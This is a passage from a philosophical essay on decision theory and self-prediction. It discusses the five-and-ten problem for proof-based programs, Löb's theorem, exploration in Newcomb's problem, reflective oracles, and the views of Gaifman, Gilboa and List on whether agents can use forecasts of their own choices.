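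In the passage on deliberation that Liu and Price discuss, Ramsey read "if I do p, q will result" as "either not-p or q", where p is up to us. Read this way, "if I take the 10, I get nothing" means "either I don't take the 10 or I get nothing", which the program makes true by not taking the 10.

People can have equally strange beliefs about what they won't do. If Anna is offered the same two bills, she knows she will take the 10. If someone asks what would make her take the 5, she might say, as in Demski and Garrabrant's example, that she would have to be blind. This does her no harm because her strange belief is about the bill she ought to leave, whereas the program's strange conclusion is about the bill it ought to take.

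It's hard to say which rule of rationality the program breaks. Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* starts from the common definition that a choice is rational if it is optimal given the agent's preferences and beliefs. On this definition, people who sold their homes because a preacher predicted that God would take the elect into heaven in May 2011 may have acted rationally, and a critic has to object to their beliefs. If we count what the program has proved as its beliefs, its choice is rational too, and the critic can't say that those beliefs are false. The critic has to object instead that a true statement of the form "either not-p or q" doesn't establish what *would* happen if the agent did p.

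### Acting against the proof

One remedy, which researchers call playing chicken with the universe, is to prevent the program from ever proving what it will do. The program first looks for a proof that it won't take one of the bills, and if it finds such a proof, it takes that bill.

Suppose the program could still prove "if I take 10, I get 0". From the payout program's code it can also prove "if I take 10, I get 10". It can't get both amounts, so it could prove that it doesn't take the 10. But if it found a proof of that, it would take the 10, and the statement it had proved would be false. So if the axioms are sound, there is no proof that the 10 pays 0. The program finds only the true payoffs and takes the 10.

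This rule builds the weak thesis into the program, because the program can't be certain which option it will take or reject. Like Anna when she defied her own forecasts, the program would defy a forecast of its own choice, but it never has to.

The drawback is that the threat applies to every option, however bad. If a programmer makes a mistake in the axioms, the program might do something disastrous because it has proved that it won't. The first search also has to run longer than the second, because the proof that the program won't take the 10 builds on the misleading proof and is slightly longer.

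### Doubt and random exploration

A program may have its own code and still be uncertain whether its hardware will run it correctly. Demski and Garrabrant warn that this uncertainty often doesn't help. They describe an agent that takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. The agent avoids the right path because it would take that path only if it were damaged, and a damaged agent would do many other harmful things.

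Suppose the program takes the $10 bill only when it is damaged, which happens one time in a million, and a damaged program drops the money nine times in ten. Its expected payoff given that it takes the $10 is then 0.1 × $10 = $1, compared with $5 for taking the $5. Both acts have a probability above zero, so the evidential calculation no longer divides by zero, but it still recommends the $5. An agent can therefore satisfy the weak thesis and still be misled by its self-forecast. A causal theorist would say that taking the $10 is a sign of damage but doesn't cause it.

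A better way to use uncertainty is to make the program try each act occasionally. If it takes the other bill at random 1% of the time, it can learn over many rounds that taking the $10 pays more. After that, exploring costs it an average of 0.01 × $5 = 5 cents a round. The program must not be able to predict when it is about to explore, or it might treat those rounds as a different kind of situation and fail to learn from them. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent too sure of its action should take a different one, which resembles playing chicken but uses probabilities.

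However, exploration shows what happens when the program does something *unpredictably*, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing regularly. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have foreseen it, but the interviewer would never have hired someone who would steal regularly.

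The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor foresees the program's usual choice but not its random departures from it. If the program usually takes one box, the rare rounds in which it takes both pay $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it usually takes both, the rare rounds in which it takes one pay nothing instead of $1,000. Either way, it learns that taking both boxes pays more, and it ends up with $1,000 a round. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a general result from 2021 that agents that learn the value of each action can settle only on policies that are ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense, which may not be the best ones. A two-boxer wouldn't count this as a fault, but it means that exploration isn't neutral between the decision theories.

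### Changing what the program looks for

The program could instead search for any proof of what both bills pay, starting with the shortest, and take the bill that pays more. The proof that the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays 10 is short, so the program takes the 10. But if the payout program arrives at the same amounts through a long calculation, a misleading proof can be shorter, because the straightforward proof has to work through the calculation and the misleading one can skip it. Another option is to stop the original program's search before it reaches any misleading proof. It would then take the 10, but only because that is its default.

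A comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes a neater rule. For each bill, the program finds the highest minimum payoff it can prove, and it takes the bill with the higher one. Acting on a misleading proof then no longer makes its conclusion true. If the program proved that the 5 pays at least 1,000, it would take the 5 and get 5, which would make the conclusion false. Sound axioms can't prove a false conclusion, so the program takes the 10.

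The rule can still fail when the payoff depends on what is provable about the program. Suppose the program can search through all possible proofs, and the 10 pays nothing if there is a proof that the program won't take it, and 10 otherwise. To guarantee itself the 10, the program has to prove that if there is a proof that it won't take the 10, then it won't take it. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can prove that it won't take the 10. But if it could prove that, it could also prove that taking the 10 guarantees any amount, so it would take the 10. It would then have proved something false, which sound axioms rule out. So it can't prove that taking the 10 would pay 10, and it takes the 5, though the 10 would have paid.

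### Leaving a hole for the agent

A different remedy, based on causal models, is to set the act from outside and see what follows. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* describes an agent that compares altered copies of itself. Each copy is identical to the original until it reaches the decision, then immediately takes one particular bill. The copy that takes the $10 bill gets $10 whatever the original would have done, so the agent takes the $10 bill.

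The comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* that proposes the best-guarantee rule also objects to a similar remedy, which keeps the agent's own code out of the axioms. According to the comment, this remedy works by "reintroducing a cartesian barrier" between the decision process and everything else. The barrier does no harm when the agent is only choosing between two bills. But if the world contains a second program with the same code, we have to decide whether altering the first program also alters the second. If it doesn't, the remedy gives the same advice as causal decision theory in such cases, and if it does, the remedy is closer to functional decision theory.

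Demski and Garrabrant think the five-and-ten problem looks easy because we see it from outside. We describe a world with a hole where the agent goes, try different agents in it and compare the results. They say making the hole is "most of the work", and an agent inside the world has to do this itself.

Aryal and colleagues have built an agent that is given the hole. It is *infra-Bayesian*, meaning that when it has no grounds for choosing one set of probabilities, it considers several and judges each policy by the one that gives the lowest expected value. They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and $10 or nothing in the closed one. The predictor reads the agent's policy, its probability of taking one box, and the chance of a one-box forecast rises with that probability, as it did for Anna. At 90% accuracy, always taking one box earns 0.9 × 10 = $9 on average,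 and always taking both earns 0.1 × 10 + 1 = $2. The agent took one box whenever the accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy with these payoffs. Its worst-case reasoning seems to have contributed little, since it had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. It chose well because it compared whole policies using a model that already specified what each would lead to. An agent like this wouldn't be misled by the proof about the 10, because it doesn't work out the results of its options from facts about its own code.

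The most ambitious remedy would be a theory of what would follow from a choice that the agent doesn't make. Theories of counterfactuals usually consider the possible situations most similar to the actual one, but these can be hard to identify, as Bonanno shows with a comic strip. A father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because it is more likely that the bridge is on fire than that all his sensible friends went mad at once. The program's case is harder because its code always gives the same output in the same situation. If it takes the 5, it is logically impossible for that code to take the 10 in that situation, and most theories of counterfactuals don't cover logical impossibilities. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as an open problem.

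### An oracle that answers at random

The program in the five-and-ten problem has a stable forecast that it should not have used. Other programs have no stable forecast, such as one that checks whether it will output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The box with the red and green lights has the same problem.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that can answer even this program correctly. It takes questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than c?" It must answer yes if the probability is above c and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly c, it may answer at random.

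Suppose the defiant program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, and let y be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − y. If that probability were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, so the program would never output 1. If it were below 0.5, the oracle would have to answer no every time, so the program would always output 1. The only consistent value is y = 0.5, where the program outputs 1 half the time and the oracle may answer at random.

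Anna's brother also used randomness when he tossed a coin to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.51, but each number he announced was wrong, whereas the oracle is always right because it may answer either way at exactly 0.5. A theorem related to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that consistent answers always exist, even for many programs that query the oracle about one another. Game theory uses random play similarly. If two players of rock-paper-scissors could each predict the other better than chance, their forecasts would contradict each other, but the contradiction disappears if both play at random.

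An oracle of this kind gives the defier a stable forecast, but it doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. Even if the oracle truthfully answered that the program will take the $5, the program would still need to work out what it would get by taking the $10. No ordinary computer could answer all such questions, though one could do so for a limited set of programs that always finish.

### Reasons that refer to the choice

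Gaifman (1999) argued in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* that an agent shouldn't use forecasts of its own choice at all, because they make its reasoning circular. In one puzzle, Adam can take one box containing $10 or two such boxes, and the completely trustworthy Mr. Z promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Taking both boxes is the rational choice, so Adam considers taking one to earn the bonus. But giving up $10 to gain $100 would be rational, so taking one box wouldn't earn the bonus, and taking both looks better again.

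Gaifman compares this to the sentence "what I am saying now is false". In his view, Adam can't use the offer as a reason for anything and should take both boxes for the $20. In a second version, Mr. Z promises the bonus for acting *rationally*. Adam takes both boxes and gets the bonus, but it gives him no extra reason to take both. If the second box were hard to open, he shouldn't spend more than $10 to open it. This version is like the sentence "what I am saying now is true", which leads to no contradiction but has nothing to support it except itself. The program's proof about the two bills is closer to this version.

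Gaifman's general rule is that a person's reasons for an option may refer to the option but not to her *choosing* it. He makes an exception for what other people will think of the choice, as when someone meets a friend at the airport so that the friend will know she came. The rule excludes a person's estimate of how likely she is to choose an option, because the estimate refers to her choosing it. He concludes that Levi and Spohn were right.

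Another of Gaifman's examples resembles Death in Damascus. Eve is inclined to lend Clive money, but Cassandra, an excellent judge of people, warns her that he probably won't repay it and adds that Eve will lend it anyway. Eve takes a weighted average of Cassandra's probabilities and her own, at first giving Cassandra's a weight of 0.8.

| Outcome of lending | Value to Eve | Eve's probability | Cassandra's probability |
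|---|---|---|---|
| Clive repays with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Clive repays without interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Clive doesn't repay | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Not lending is worth 0. If Cassandra's weight is 0.8, lending is worth −0.86, so Eve should refuse. But refusing would prove Cassandra wrong about Eve. If that lowers Cassandra's weight to 0.7, lending is worth 0.36, so Eve should lend. Lending would prove Cassandra right and raise her weight again.

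Someone who follows Skyrms would look for an equilibrium, which here requires an average weight of about 0.73. Gaifman instead argues that Eve can't use Cassandra's advice to make her choice and also use that choice to judge the advice, so she should ignore the forecast about herself and refuse. He says she then has no rational ground for regret. This is hard to accept, because her refusal gives her new evidence that Cassandra makes mistakes, and on the same figures she should now think lending would have been better.

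Gaifman also concedes that probabilities for one's own choices are harmless as long as they don't affect deliberation, which they usually don't. So he objects, as Levi did in 2007, only to using these probabilities in deliberation.

His rule solves the five-and-ten problem. To prove that taking the 10 pays 0, the program must use the fact that it takes the 5, so the rule excludes that reason. The program can prove from the payout program's code alone that taking the 10 pays 10.

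But the rule also excludes reasoning that seems useful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Some people think that identical twins should nevertheless cooperate, because each can expect the other to choose the same way. Gaifman rejects this as circular. He adds that similar players needn't make correlated choices, just as identical coins tossed in separate rooms land independently. This is true of coins and perhaps of twins, but two copies of a deterministic program must give the same output if they receive the same input.

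Critch used his version of Löb's theorem to show that programs can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by proving things about one another. In a simple case, each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, so both cooperate and each gets 2 instead of 1. The same kind of argument costs the program choosing between $5 and $10 five dollars. But since it leads to a good result in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an argument of this kind can't be wrong merely because it supports itself.

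### Can free choice be known?

In *Can Free Choice Be Known?* (1993), the economist Itzhak Gilboa also started from identical players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He suggested that the case reveals a possible inconsistency in the usual models of knowledge and decision, and that a model should not assume that an agent knows her own choice. In a later version that Bonanno quotes, he limits this restriction to the moment of choosing, which he calls an "atom of decision". An agent can still be quite sure that she won't decide to jump out of the window tomorrow, because her later self counts as a different agent for this purpose.

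Bonanno points out that standard models in game theory assume that each player is certain of her own choice. They therefore need counterfactuals to represent what she thinks the other options would have led to, and the program went wrong on such counterfactuals. He prefers to model a player's beliefs before she chooses, when she has beliefs about what each option will lead to but none about which one she will take. Her choice is rational if it is the best one given those beliefs, so two people with the same beliefs can choose differently, one rationally and the other not.

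It is harder to see how a program could leave out its beliefs about its own choice. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that follows it, has its own code and knows its situation must be certain what it will do. Gilboa accepted that something similar is true of people. In *Decision theory presupposes free will*, List (2024) quotes him as writing in 2007 that free will is an illusion that requires us to "suspend knowledge about oneself", though Gilboa thought the illusion essential to rational choice.

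List denies that having more than one possible option is an illusion. Decision theory distinguishes the options that are possible from those that are rational, and if only one option were possible, there would be nothing to recommend. He thinks we should look for these possibilities at the level where we explain behaviour by beliefs and goals, rather than in the physics of the brain. Similarly, we could say that the program could have taken the $10, although its code makes this impossible. But the program would still need a way to calculate what it would have received if it had taken the $10. If it suspends knowledge about itself, as Gilboa suggests, a programmer has to decide which knowledge to suspend. If the program keeps too much, it may find the misleading proof again, and if it suspends too much, it can't recognise a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.
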